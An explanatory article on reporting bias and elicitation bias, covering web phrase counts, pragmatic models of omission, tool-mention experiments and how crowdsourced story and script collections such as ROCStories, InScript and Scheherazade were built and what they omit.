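# Reporting bias and elicitation bias in crowdsourced stories and commonsense data

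## What reporting bias and elicitation bias are

Reporting bias is the gap between how common something is in the world and how often people write about it. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) showed how wide this gap can be, using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The writers mentioned somebody's eyes 18,455,030 times and somebody's spleen 47,216 times, roughly 390 to one, though nearly everyone has both. They wrote "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time".

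Elicitation bias is a pattern in collected text that comes from the task, instructions, examples or pay that the writers received. Both biases affect efforts to collect commonsense knowledge, the facts about everyday life that nearly every adult in a community knows and expects others to know. Researchers who want computers to have this knowledge have often gathered it by asking large numbers of people for stories, descriptions and plain statements of fact. But these are the facts people are least inclined to write down, and asking for them changes what people write.

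### What the counts show

Gordon and Van Durme wanted to know whether a program could learn general knowledge by reading. Researchers had mostly assumed that the more often a claim occurs in a corpus (a body of text assembled for study or for training a program), the more likely it is to be true. Some evidence supports this assumption. Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may have eyes", processed a mixture of books, news, blogs and Wikipedia. It produced 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the reverse. Frequency was a much worse guide to truth for claims about bodies and daily life. In the table, the web column for body parts counts how often each word appears after "his", "her", "my" or "your".

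| Word or phrase | Web text | Claims extracted by Knext |
|---|---|---|
| Eye(s) | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
| Liver | 246,937 | 9,452 |
| Spleen | 47,216 | 1,568 |
| Gallbladder | 17,419 | 991 |
| Murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| Breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| Hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| Was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| Was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

The body parts are the best evidence here, because nobody disputes the true ratio. The counts for actions are less reliable. A search for "was late" also catches "it was late", meaning the hour. Knext avoids this mistake by looking for a person as the subject, and its gap between late and on time is far wider. Knext also ranks breathing above murder, reversing the order in the raw web counts, because it discarded mentions of murder without a victim on the grounds that the verb needs an object. So the software that processes a corpus can add its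 own distortion, and for murder and breathing the raw web counts are the better guide to what people wrote.

### Frequency and mention rate

A small formula keeps the parts of the problem separate:

expected mentions of x = N × p(x) × m(x)

N is the number of occasions on which x could come up, such as visits to a restaurant. The real-world frequency, p(x), is the share of those occasions on which x happens or holds. The mention rate, m(x), is the probability that a writer mentions x when it happens or holds. If m were the same for everything, the number of mentions of each thing would be proportional to how often it happens or holds. Reporting bias arises because m varies with x, and m tends to be low for whatever readers can work out for themselves. The usual explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which tells speakers to be as informative as necessary and no more.

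The number of times writers mention an event is the product of how often it happens and how often they mention it when it does, so the count alone doesn't show how common the event is. In an invented set of 1,000 restaurant visits, customers read a menu on 900, and writers mention it 1% of the time. A fight breaks out on 10, and writers mention it 90% of the time. Both events get nine mentions, though menu reading is 90 times as common.

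The punctuality figures raise the same problem with real data. If people arrive late on one occasion in five, the web counts imply that writers mention lateness about sixty times as readily as punctuality. If people arrive late half the time, the factor is fifteen. If they arrive late on fifteen occasions out of sixteen, there is no reporting bias. The counts are consistent with all three rates, and only experience of the world rules out the last. Gordon and Van Durme therefore did not attempt a full model of reporting bias, which would need real-world frequencies for everything of interest. They found outside figures for a few things, including vehicle crashes.

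The same problem arises in data where only some true cases are labeled and everything else is unlabeled. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of methods for such data, explains that missing labels can mean either that true cases are rare or that they are rarely labeled, so the share of true cases can't be estimated without further assumptions. The survey makes this point about the easier case, in which every true case is equally likely to be labeled. Text is harder because obvious facts are less likely to be stated than surprising ones.

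The two factors are easier to separate in photographs. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) built an image classifier with two parts. One estimates whether a thing is present in the picture, and the other estimates whether a person would mention it if it is present. For example, people mention the color yellow for a yellow scooter but leave it out for a bunch of bananas. Other annotators had already marked the objects in one of the photo collections, so Misra and colleagues could also compute mention rates directly. Caption writers mentioned the most neglected object about half as often as it appeared. The paper's equation also includes a term for mentions of things that are absent, which the short formula omits. This term is probably small for captions but not for fiction, and some of the murders described on the web presumably come from novels.

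Stories rely on omission more than captions do. The standard explanation is that readers fill the gaps using scripts, the usual sequences of events in familiar activities. The AI researcher Roger Schank set out the idea in the 1970s and developed it with the psychologist Robert Abelson in a 1977 book. *Using Knowledge to Understand* (Schank, 1975) sketches a restaurant script that runs from entering and finding a table to paying the cashier and leaving. A reader who learns that John went into a restaurant and ordered a hamburger infers from the script that he sat down. The storyteller can leave this out without confusing the reader, but a program that counts events in the text will miss it.

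People leave out obvious actions even when asked directly to list them. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) gave each of 161 Stanford undergraduates one of five routines, such as a restaurant meal or a visit to the doctor, and asked for a list of about twenty actions that people generally do. Depending on the routine, 55 to 75 percent of the students listed the most popular actions, which for the restaurant included ordering, eating and paying. Almost everyone who goes to a restaurant eats, so p for eating is close to one, but m is well below one.

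### When the task shapes the text

Those lists were a second attempt. Bower and colleagues first told students to write "a completely common, boring story" about a lecture or a doctor's visit. The students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures, or described the frustration of waiting for the doctor. The researchers then asked for a list of central actions instead, and agreement was high. Of the 730 actions listed for the restaurant, only four were mentioned by just one student. The two tasks covered the same kinds of events, so m in the formula depends on the task as well as on x.

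Most recent collections come from crowdsourcing, in which a researcher posts a small paid task on a website and many people each complete it a few times. Asai, Evensen and colleagues (2018) gathered the 100,000 short accounts of happy moments in *HappyDB* this way, after testing their instructions. Workers who saw five sample answers, including a son's hug in the morning and a sunset on the porch, wrote one trial batch of 300 moments. Workers who saw no samples wrote another 300. Words from the samples made up 6.4 percent of the words counted in the first batch (213 of 3,328) and 3.5 percent in the second (126 of 3,578). "Son" and "woke" were among the twenty most common words only in the first batch.

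That is a pure case of elicitation bias, and Asai and colleagues removed the samples before the main collection. The difference is significant on a standard test, though the test treats every word as independent. They asked each worker for three moments, so each batch may have come from only about a hundred people.

The time period in the question, a less visible choice, also affected what people reported. Half the accounts in the full collection answer a question about the past 24 hours, and half answer one about the past three months. Food comes up in 19.2 percent of the 24-hour accounts and 13.1 percent of the three-month accounts, while school rises from 4.3 to 6.7 percent. Three months include far more meals than a day, but they also include holidays, exams and proposals, so any one meal is less likely to take one of the three places.

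The two terms overlap because reporting bias is a gap between text and the world, and elicitation bias is a cause of that gap. A task can widen or narrow the gap, depending on how well it is chosen.

### Sampling, artifacts and the medical term

Unrepresentative sampling is a problem with who writes, which is separate from what the researcher asks for. About 86 percent of the HappyDB workers lived in the United States, and all of Bower's subjects were Stanford undergraduates. New instructions would not make either group resemble the world's population, so the remedy is to recruit different people. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It cites work in which people from different cultures described different features of the same image under the same instructions, which is a sampling difference. It then asks what people in all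 the groups leave out, which is reporting bias.

The term "annotation artifact" is narrower. It means a cue left by the data collection that predicts the right answer to a test item without the intended reasoning. Elicitation bias can produce artifacts, but it doesn't always. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the instructions for 14 crowdsourced language tests with the questions that workers then wrote. For one set of questions, about how long events last, all three examples in the instructions began with "how long", and so did 87.6 percent of the questions in the finished test. The instructions shaped what the workers wrote, but the phrase doesn't help predict whether a haircut takes half an hour or half a day, so it isn't an artifact in this sense. If the workers had also made most of the wrong answers absurdly large, the size of an answer would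 be an artifact.

In medicine, "reporting bias" has an older and different meaning. Catalog of Bias, in *Reporting biases*, defines it as a distortion that arises when people involved in a study selectively disclose or withhold information. For example, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared journal articles on four antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration. All 15 trials that the agency judged positive were published in a way that matched its verdict, but only 7 of the 15 negative trials were.

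The same calculation applies here, with a lower mention rate for bad news. But a company that hides a trial misleads doctors, whereas readers aren't misled when a novelist never mentions a character's spleen. Turner and colleagues also had a complete list to check against, because companies must report all such trials to the agency to win approval, but no such list exists for everyday events like dinners.

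### Training and testing

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In training, it predicts a hidden word in a passage, either the next word or some other one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more probable. Over billions of repetitions, the model learns grammar and many facts. Because the model is trained to predict what people wrote, the training rewards a good estimate of p × m rather than of p.

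*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes how reporting bias makes likely and unlikely events harder for a model to tell apart, because text under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones. Impossible events hardly occur in text at all, and models correctly give them low scores.

Findings on how much reporting bias models inherit have changed over time. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of the time could partly fill in frequent but unspoken facts but overestimated very rare ones. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger models on the typical colors of objects and concluded that they can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues go further and write that large commonsense corpora overcame the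 problem for text, though they find that it persists in vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. However, crowd workers wrote much of the material in those corpora, so using them to correct reporting bias introduces elicitation bias.

The same distortions can also enter through the test, in either its questions or its answer key. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) points out that Shwartz and Choi took their correct answers about color from word pairs in Wikipedia, so their answer key had a reporting bias too. If "green banana" is more common in text than "yellow banana", as Kamath and colleagues suggest, a model that answers "yellow" will lose marks on a test whose key was built by counting word pairs.

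Another weakness of crowdsourced tests is that the same workers usually write both the training and the test questions, following the same instructions. Parmar and colleagues found that the most frequent wording in each set of instructions appeared, on average, in 59 percent of the training items and 62 percent of the test items. Some of these wordings, such as "what is", are so ordinary that people might have used them anyway. But when ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tests with and without the examples in the instructions, removing the examples reduced the use of that wording from 68 to 38 percent for one test and from 32 to 8 percent for the other.

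The effect on scores was modest. Across seven of the tests, a small model trained on all the data averaged 56.4 out of 100 on items with the favored wording and 52.4 on the rest, while a larger model averaged 54.8 and 53.4. Neither gap is visible from the overall score alone.

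## Why writers leave out the obvious

To predict what a corpus will be missing, its builder needs to know what raises and lowers the mention rate, m. Most explanations start from the maxim of quantity in Grice's 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation", which is that speakers should give as much information as is needed and no more than that. Someone who hears that John went grocery shopping will assume that he paid, so adding "he paid the cashier" breaks the maxim.

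Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, note that Grice suspected the half of his maxim of quantity that forbids saying too much didn't hold. Saying too much may only waste a little time, whereas saying too little can leave the listener unable to follow. They also cite a good deal of evidence that people say too much and that listeners put up with it. This is awkward for anyone who explains reporting bias by quoting Grice, because the explanation relies on the half of the maxim he trusted less.

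### Five hypotheses about text

Gordon and Van Durme turned the maxim into five hypotheses about what people write and supported them with examples rather than tests. The main hypothesis is that the more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of a sentence. People don't write "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because owning the book follows from paying for it, but they do write that they crashed the car and wrecked it, because a crash might only scratch a car.

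Whether a fact is expected depends on what the writer has already said. A writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen seldom adds that the person was born in Canada, but may well mention that the person was born in Egypt. So a fact has no fixed mention rate, because it can be worth stating in one paragraph and pointless in another.

Two more hypotheses are that people report what they value even when it is unsurprising, and that they leave out unusual facts that are trivial. In Gordon and Van Durme's example, those reporting on a forest fire write about the homes destroyed and the people killed, but say little about the chipmunks. Hardly anyone writes about a scratch on the left bicep, though it may be rarer than a pregnancy.

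It is often hard to tell whether writers mention an event frequently because it is surprising or because people care about it. "Won the race" occurs 66,011 times in the web text that Gordon and Van Durme used, and "lost the race" 10,430 times, though most races have more losers than winners. Both explanations fit, since winning is unexpected for any one runner in a large field and people also care about it more than losing.

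Genre also affects what writers report. Sports pages over-report games compared with crimes, and other publications over-report other subjects. Genre is the easiest influence for corpus builders to control, because they choose it. People asked for stories also tend to write about things going wrong, as Bower and colleagues found when their students couldn't write a boring story.

The last hypothesis covers knowledge that people almost never put into words. They learn some of it before they can talk, such as that solid objects keep their shape and that nobody can walk through a wall, and some of it along with the language, such as that a person who has died is dead. For facts like these, m is close to zero, so collecting ten times as much text would help very little.

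Together, the hypotheses can explain almost any count after the fact. A researcher can attribute frequent mentions of a common thing to people valuing it, and rare mentions to people expecting it. To predict the count in advance, the researcher has to measure expectedness or value separately from the text. Most of the experiments have focused on expectedness, which is much easier to measure because researchers can ask people to guess.

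### A model of the choice

The rational speech act model, which the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses Grice's idea as a formula. A speaker has a meaning in mind and several ways to put it. The speaker favors wordings from which a listener would recover the meaning, and wordings that take little effort:

P(utterance | meaning) ∝ exp(α[log L(meaning | utterance) − cost])

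L is the probability that a listener who hears the utterance will infer the intended meaning. The cost is the effort of producing the utterance. The number α sets how reliably the speaker picks the better utterance. At zero the speaker chooses at random, and at high values the speaker almost always picks the best one. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so each utterance's probability is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

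In an invented example, a writer describing a stabbing can name the weapon or just write "stabbed". Let α be 1, with a cost of 1 for naming the weapon and 0 for leaving it out. Naming the weapon leaves no doubt, so L is 1 and the score is exp(log 1 − 1), or about 0.37. If "stabbed" alone suggests a knife with probability 0.90 and an ice pick with probability 0.02, those probabilities are also the scores for leaving each weapon out. The writer therefore names a knife with probability 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.90), about 29 percent, and an ice pick with probability 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.02), about 95 percent.

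If readers' expectations match the world, 1,000 stabbings include 900 with knives and 20 with ice picks. At these mention rates, writers name about 261 of the knives and 19 of the ice picks. Knives are 45 times as common as ice picks but get only about 14 times as many mentions. The corpus understates the difference, though it still shows that knives are more common.

If α rises to 5, the writer names a knife about 1 percent of the time and an ice pick almost always, so the corpus contains about ten mentions of knives and twenty of ice picks. As the preference for leaving out the obvious gets stronger, it first flattens the counts and can then reverse them, as with murder and breathing on the web. But the model has no term for how much people care about murder. A researcher could add one by making the writer more likely to state facts that people value, and would then need a way to measure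 value.

### Knives, ice picks and watering cans

Psychologists have tested the prediction mainly with tools, because English grammar makes mentioning them optional. "She swept the floor" is a complete sentence without "with a broom." In the best-known experiment, by Brown and Dell in 1987, people retold short stories in which a character used a typical or an atypical tool, such as a knife or an ice pick for a stabbing. *Language in dialogue* (Kuhlen and Brennan, 2012) reports that speakers mentioned the atypical tools more often and earlier in the sentence.

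The result also holds outside spoken English. *Pragmatic and Linguistic Constraints on Message Formulation* repeated the experiment with 20 hearing-impaired users of English and 20 of American Sign Language, each of whom retold 20 stories. The signers were more explicit overall, and the tool's importance seemed to affect their choices more, so mention rates measured in one language may not carry over to another.

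The most useful source on actual mention rates is Grigoroglou and Papafragou (2016), *Are children flexible speakers?*. They asked 24 adults and 24 children aged four and five to describe video clips of everyday actions. In half the clips, the actor used an atypical tool, such as a hat to water the plants. To measure expectedness, the researchers had separately asked other people which tool they would use, and the adults among them named the typical tool in 73 percent of their answers and the atypical one in less than 6 percent.

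In a second experiment, 30 adults and 60 children saw pairs of drawings that differed only in the tool, such as a woman sweeping with a broom and her twin sweeping with a tree branch. They had to tell a listener what the twin circled in red was doing.

| Task | Speakers | Named the atypical tool | Named the typical tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a video clip | Adults | 87% | 22% |
| Describe a video clip | Children (4–5) | 36% | 6% |
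| Pick out one of two drawings | Adults | 93% | 88% |
| Pick out one of two drawings | Older children (average 5½) | 43% | 19% |
| Pick out one of two drawings | Younger children (average 4½) | 27% | 8% |

The adults' rates for the video clips are close to those in the invented example. If a listener would guess the typical tool 73 percent of the time and the atypical one 3 percent of the time, the rates fit the formula with α at about 1 and a cost of about 1.6. Two measurements will nearly always fit a formula with two adjustable numbers, so this doesn't test the model. But it suggests that for ordinary tools the counts are flattened, not reversed.

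The drawings show that whether people mention an obvious detail depends heavily on why they are describing something. Adults named the typical tool 22 percent of the time when they were just describing a clip, and 88 percent of the time when the tool was the only way to tell two pictures apart. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different materials, but the gap is large. Corpus builders who want obvious facts written down can set a task that writers can't complete without stating them.

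Children were much worse at this, but did better when the listener interacted with them. Grigoroglou and Papafragou, in *Interactive Contexts Increase Informativeness in Children's Referential Communication* (2019), used the same drawings with 96 children and 30 adults. The adults named the tool 93 percent of the time and the children 23 percent. When the task became a guessing game, in which the listener asked which picture it was and marked a guess with a sticker, a new group of 48 children named the tool 49 percent of the time. Across all ages, speakers still named atypical tools more often than typical ones (72 versus 63 percent in the game).

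All of these people were talking to someone in the room. In *Tell it like it (usually) is(n't)*, Kapron-King, Fletcher and colleagues looked instead at writing that nobody had commissioned. From four months of Reddit comments, they extracted statements that someone did something with or without a particular tool. Filtering by hand left 499 combinations of verb, object and tool, and 206 people rated how typical each tool was from 1 to 11.

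Raters gave tools in "with" mentions an average typicality score of 6.6, compared with 7.4 for tools in "without" mentions. Commenters wrote about eating spaghetti with a spoon, which the raters found odd (3.0), and about eating chili without one, though a spoon is the normal choice (9.6). In the statistical analysis, each additional point of typicality lowered the odds that a mention used "with" rather than "without" by about 16 percent.

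The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak. An average of 6.6 is above the middle of the scale, so commenters often mentioned fairly typical tools. The study also counts only comments that mention a tool, so it doesn't estimate how often writers leave the tool out. Some of the least typical entries, such as brushing teeth with a brick or a shotgun, are presumably jokes.

### For the reader or for the writer

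Leaving out the knife saves time for both the reader and the writer. Brown and Dell tested which of these explains the omission. Some listeners had pictures that showed the weapon, and others had no pictures. If speakers were responding to listeners' needs, they should have named the ice pick more often for listeners without pictures, but they did not. Brown and Dell concluded that speakers say what is easiest for themselves, and that this happens to suit most listeners as well. Speakers may mention an unusual tool because it is more prominent in their own minds.

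The experiment's weak point was its listeners. Kuhlen and Brennan explain that the researchers had two assistants play the listener across 80 sessions, hearing the same stories again and again. By the end, the assistants must have known the stories better than the speakers did, and their reactions may have shown it. That may be why the speakers made no allowance for listeners who supposedly didn't know the stories.

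Lockridge and Brennan (2002), in *Addressees' needs influence speakers' early syntactic choices*, repeated Brown and Dell's experiment with listeners who had never heard the stories. Speakers were more likely to mention an atypical tool when the listener had no picture, and to mention it early, in the same clause as the verb. Brennan is also an author of the review that criticizes Brown and Dell's experiment, so support from another laboratory is useful. In the video experiment by Grigoroglou and Papafragou, adults named the tool 64 percent of the time when the listener couldn't see the clip and 47 percent when she could, while children made no such adjustment. The listener was an assistant, as in Brown and Dell's experiment, so using assistants can't be the whole reason that Brown and Dell found no effect.

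Galati and Brennan (2010), in *Attenuating information in spoken communication*, separated the two explanations in another way. Each of 20 speakers watched a Road Runner cartoon and described it three times, twice to one listener and once to another. Speakers mentioned about as many events to a new listener as in their first telling, but fewer when they repeated the story to the same listener. If they had cut events because they were tired of telling the story, they should have cut them for the new listener too. The difference between the two retellings was about 2.5 percentage points, or two events from a list of 85.

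Speakers adjust to their listeners at least a little, but typicality matters much more. In the video experiment, typicality changed the adults' mention rate by 65 points, while the listener's view changed it by 17. A corpus builder can therefore predict more about what writers will mention from how typical something is than from who will read about it.

A crowd worker writing a story about taking a bath usually doesn't know who will read it. Do, Papafragou and Trueswell (2022) distinguish adjustments to any member of one's linguistic or cultural community from adjustments to a particular listener, and the worker can make only the first kind. Under either explanation, the worker will probably not mention filling the tub with water, so the dispute hardly matters for predicting what an existing corpus lacks.

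Why writers leave out the obvious matters for the design of a new task. If they do it only because it is easier, asking them to write for a small child or a visitor from another planet should have little effect. Prompting for each step separately should work better, because it brings the steps to mind. If they do it for the reader's sake, a convincing description of an ignorant reader should draw out much more of what they would normally omit. Experiments with image captions have since varied the instructions directly.

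Even on the second view, describing a reader may not be enough. *Speakers' experiences and audience design* argues that speakers must first notice that they need to adjust, and then overcome a tendency to be brief. Workers paid a fixed amount per story have another reason to be brief. They may also suspect that the real reader is the researcher, who already knows how a bath works, which would put them in the same position as Brown and Dell's speakers.

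But the lack of a reader doesn't always make people say less. In conversation, people use shorter and shorter descriptions for a thing they mention repeatedly. Galati and Brennan cite evidence that speakers shorten these descriptions much less when talking to a silent listener, an imaginary one or a tape recorder. When they have no sign that the listener has understood, they seem to keep the detail in case it's needed.

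What writers leave out also depends on their purpose. Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories*, mention a finding that people quote others word for word when told to be accurate, but not when asked to entertain. A worker who thinks the task is to entertain will presumably leave out obvious details such as the taps and the towel, whoever the reader is.

### When people do state the obvious

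People sometimes mention very ordinary things. The web text contains "brown hair" 594,997 times and "red hair" 382,989 times. Expectedness still affects these counts. If a population had ten brown-haired people for every redhead, they would mean that writers mention red hair about six times as readily. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the frequent mentions of brown hair to value, since hair color is part of how we describe someone we have met.

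Speakers asked to identify an object also often say "the red cup" when only one cup is in view. Kravtchenko and Demberg point out that the extra word can help the listener find the object faster, so it is debatable whether the word is redundant. The simple version of the model leaves out this benefit because L measures only whether the listener gets the right meaning, not how quickly. *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* found that people name an object's color more often when that color is unusual for it, though the experiments could not determine whether they do so for the listener's sake.

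Stating the obvious without a reason can mislead readers. Kravtchenko and Demberg wrote 24 short stories about routine activities. In one, John comes home with groceries and chats with a roommate, Susan, who tells another roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers then rated how often John usually pays, on a slider from "never" to "always". Other readers answered the same question about a version that stopped before Susan's remark. Among the 700 participants, those who read the remark tended to give lower ratings, because they assumed Susan must have had a reason to mention it.

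The effect depended heavily on emphasis. When Kravtchenko and Demberg ran the same stories with a period in place of the exclamation mark, readers were far less likely to draw the inference. Introducing the remark with "oh yeah, and" had much the same effect as the exclamation mark. So if workers are asked to spell out every step, the resulting flat list of obvious actions probably won't mislead readers. The result also weakens the case that writers have to leave out the obvious to avoid being misunderstood.

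However, ratings measure readers' inferences only indirectly. *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?* points out that the earlier studies never asked readers what they had concluded. A lower rating might mean readers thought that John usually steals the groceries, or that the roommates usually pay for him.

Other experiments also suggest that readers expect text to be newsworthy and will revise their picture of the world to fit that expectation. Kravtchenko and Demberg describe one by Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015), in which people read that someone had thrown marbles into a pool and that some of them sank. "Some" normally suggests "not all", and many readers accepted that marbles could float in that pool. In another, by Rohde, Futrell and Lucas (2021), people read about Mary, who never does things the way you'd expect. They then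 read a sentence about her chopping carrots with a shovel faster than one about her using a knife. Because the context was designed to make readers expect something odd, this doesn't show that they would read the shovel sentence faster in general.

These expectations also limit what a researcher can gain by correcting the counts in found text. If writers mention paying the cashier in one shopping trip out of a hundred, a researcher could multiply the mentions by a hundred to get the right number of payments. But writers are more likely to mention paying when the card was declined or the customer was a known thief, so a program using the corrected count would still learn the wrong things about what paying is usually like.

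Writers sometimes mention an obvious event to introduce something else. Kravtchenko and Demberg note that writers use such events to mark time, as in "after she entered the restaurant", or to return to the main story after an interruption. A restaurant visit mentioned this way may have been quite ordinary up to that point.

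## What story collections asked for and what they got

Researchers who commission stories choose the topic, length, pay and instructions, all of which affect what writers leave out. Three projects hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but made very different choices. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) describes ROCStories, a collection of about 50,000 very short stories. *InScript* (Modi, Anikina and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of longer stories about ten activities, such as taking a bath. *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence* (Li, 2015) describes stories collected to train Scheherazade, a program that works out how a situation usually unfolds.

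| | ROCStories | InScript | Scheherazade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Writer's choice | One of ten activities | One of nine situations |
| Length | Five sentences of up to 70 characters | At least 150 words | 10 to 20 sentences |
| Main instruction | A realistic story with nothing irrelevant | Write as if explaining it to a child | Give the complete sequence, one activity per sentence |
| Pay per story | 26 cents on average | 50 cents | 60 cents to $1 |
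| Stories | 49,255 approved | 1,000, of which 910 kept | 509 |

### Five sentences and nothing irrelevant

Mostafazadeh and colleagues wanted stories in which one event leads to another, so that programs could learn what usually causes what. They tried many prompts and got the best results when workers could write about anything. But they judged each trial by how many stories were incoherent, fictional or offensive, which doesn't show whether freely chosen topics covered everyday life well.

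Workers saw examples of good and bad stories before they wrote their own. One pair illustrated the rule against stating anything irrelevant. In both versions, a girl called Miley is in middle school, cheats in an exam and tries to hide it from her parents, who find out and ground her. The versions differ only in the second sentence, which is "She lived in an apartment" in the bad one and "She usually got good grades in school" in the good one.

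Under the instructions, a plain background fact therefore counted as a mistake. The good grades were acceptable, presumably because they make the cheating more surprising. Writers already tend to leave out facts that don't matter to the plot, and this rule gave them another reason to do so. Before they could start, writers also had to pass a test of the rules by judging whether five stories were acceptable.

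The number of sentences probably mattered as much as the rule. "She lived in an apartment" has only 26 characters, well under the limit of 70, but it takes up a fifth of the story. Modi and colleagues identified more than twenty kinds of step in taking a bath, and a five-sentence story can't include most of them. The character limit also made it hard for workers to fit several steps into one sentence. Mostafazadeh and colleagues set it to prevent "multi-part sentences that include unnecessary details".

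All three of the good examples describe a setback: Miley is punished, a man who thinks he is a great basketball player loses to a friend, and a hurricane washes away a family's beach house. One of the bad examples is a person's account of being happy with life, which failed because it had no beginning or end. A worker could easily have concluded that something had to go wrong in a story. The effect of these examples is hard to judge, since Bower's students wrote about frustrations even when asked for a boring story.

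The researchers did get stories with a predictable order of events. They shuffled the sentences of 50 randomly chosen stories and asked five workers to put each story back in order. The workers restored the original order in 82 percent of attempts. For 50 stories by writers with a record of consistent quality, they did so in 95 percent.

Mostafazadeh and colleagues often paid bonuses to their top workers and encouraged them to write new stories every day. These workers had a large influence on the collection. The 932 writers averaged 53 stories each, but one wrote 3,057, about 6 percent of the total. If that person liked stories about dogs or always ended on a lesson learned, a program trained on the collection would learn that pattern as though it were common knowledge.

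### Explaining a bath to a child

Modi and colleagues also tested several versions of their instructions. They settled on asking workers to tell a story about a given activity as if explaining it to a child, because this produced fairly simple and explicit stories. In one excerpt, the narrator gets up from the couch, walks to the bathroom, turns on the faucet and fills the bath with hot water. A writer would normally leave out most of these steps.

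However, workers had another reason to be explicit besides the imaginary child. They each had to write at least 150 words, and it is difficult to write that much about a bath without describing it. The collection therefore can't show whether the child or the word count made the stories explicit.

Length rules also change writers' incentives, because people paid a fixed amount per story earn more per hour by writing less. The median ROCStories worker took 2.2 minutes per story, or about $7.20 an hour at the average rate. InScript's 190 writers took 9.4 minutes on average, or about $3.20 an hour. Without the minimum length, they would have had good reason to stop sooner.

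The average InScript story had 217 words and 32 main verbs, of which 58 percent described steps in the activity. The rest described other things, such as taking a deep breath in the tub. Stories about baking a cake were among the longest and often resembled recipes. Modi and colleagues suggest that people gave more detail because recipes usually spell out each step. The shortest stories were about taking a bath, which people don't usually write instructions for. So the amount of detail depends partly on whether people are used to seeing an activity written down.

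Even with these instructions, some steps never appeared, such as unfastening a seat belt after a flight. Yet *Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts* (Wanzare, Roth and Pinkal, 2019) calls the texts in such collections "kind of unnatural" because they are so explicit and each one covers a single activity. This is a serious problem for anyone training a program to read ordinary stories, which are less explicit and cover more than one activity, but it matters much less to someone studying what happens when people take a bath.

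### Lists instead of stories

Someone who only wants the steps can ask for a list. Three collections take this approach: OMICS, from 2002, a 2010 collection by Regneri and colleagues known as SMILE, and DeScript, from 2016. Modi and colleagues describe their style as that of a telegram, with short phrases such as "get a towel" in place of full sentences. Wanzare and colleagues give their sizes:

| Collection | Activities | Lists | Average per activity |
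|---|---|---|---|
| OMICS | 175 | 9,044 | 52 |
| SMILE | 22 | 386 | 18 |
| DeScript | 40 | 4,000 | 100 |

A list leaves little room for plot, so writers are less tempted to make something go wrong. Lists are also easier to process, because each line is roughly one step and a researcher can line up the steps from different people. But lists still have gaps. In the restaurant lists that Bower's students wrote, even the most common actions were missing from at least a quarter of the answers.

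Lists of steps don't capture how people talk about events. In a story about a bath, the writer can mention "the faucet" without introducing it, because readers know that baths have faucets. A program can't learn to make that connection from lists alone. Lists also don't show which steps a storyteller would mention. DeScript's activities include the ten in InScript, so researchers can compare the two to see which steps people list but leave out of stories.

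Wanzare and colleagues point out that OMICS covers only mundane indoor activities, such as opening a door or switching off the lights. These are useful because hardly anyone would choose to write about them, but they have few steps and little of the social behavior of a restaurant meal.

### Learning a situation from stories

Scheherazade's stories fall between the two formats. Li gave workers a situation, such as John and Sally's date at the movies, and asked them to describe everything that happened, using simple sentences with one verb each. The results read much like lists, and Wanzare and colleagues count them as lists. In *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012) explain that they commissioned new stories partly because existing texts may leave out standard events that human readers already know.

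The program first groups sentences with similar meanings, so that "John showed Sally a gun" and "John pulled out his gun" might count as the same event. It discards sentences that don't fit any group. Li assumes here that people mention important events more often than unimportant ones.

Next, the program works out the order of events. For each pair, it counts the stories that mention both events and how many of those put the first before the second. It then calculates the probability that the same number of coin tosses would give a less one-sided result. If ten stories mention both buying tickets and finding seats, and nine put the tickets first, the score is about 0.99. One version of the program accepts an ordering that scores above about 0.7. A pair found in only one story can't reach 0.7.

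Finally, the program looks for events that exclude each other. If a robber escapes in some stories and the police catch him in others, but the two outcomes rarely occur together, it treats them as alternatives. The result is a graph in which arrows show which events must come first and other links show which can't happen in the same story. Li found that 60 to 80 stories, costing $36 to $80, were usually enough for a situation with 40 to 50 events.

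Combining many stories solves part of the omission problem. A step that some writers leave out can still enter the graph if others include it, and many of the groups contained only four or five sentences. But the method can't recover a step that nobody mentions, and such a step is hard to tell apart from one that almost never happens, since both appear rarely or never in the stories. The program dropped the event in which Sally slaps John because it was too rare, and it would drop an equally rare mention of John blinking.

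Li asked workers for complete sequences of events, but found that they left out very obvious causes and effects even when told not to. In early experiments, workers tended to mention either finding a table at a restaurant or sitting down, but not both. Li then used these two events as an example in the instructions, telling workers not to omit either, and reports that this had only a limited effect.

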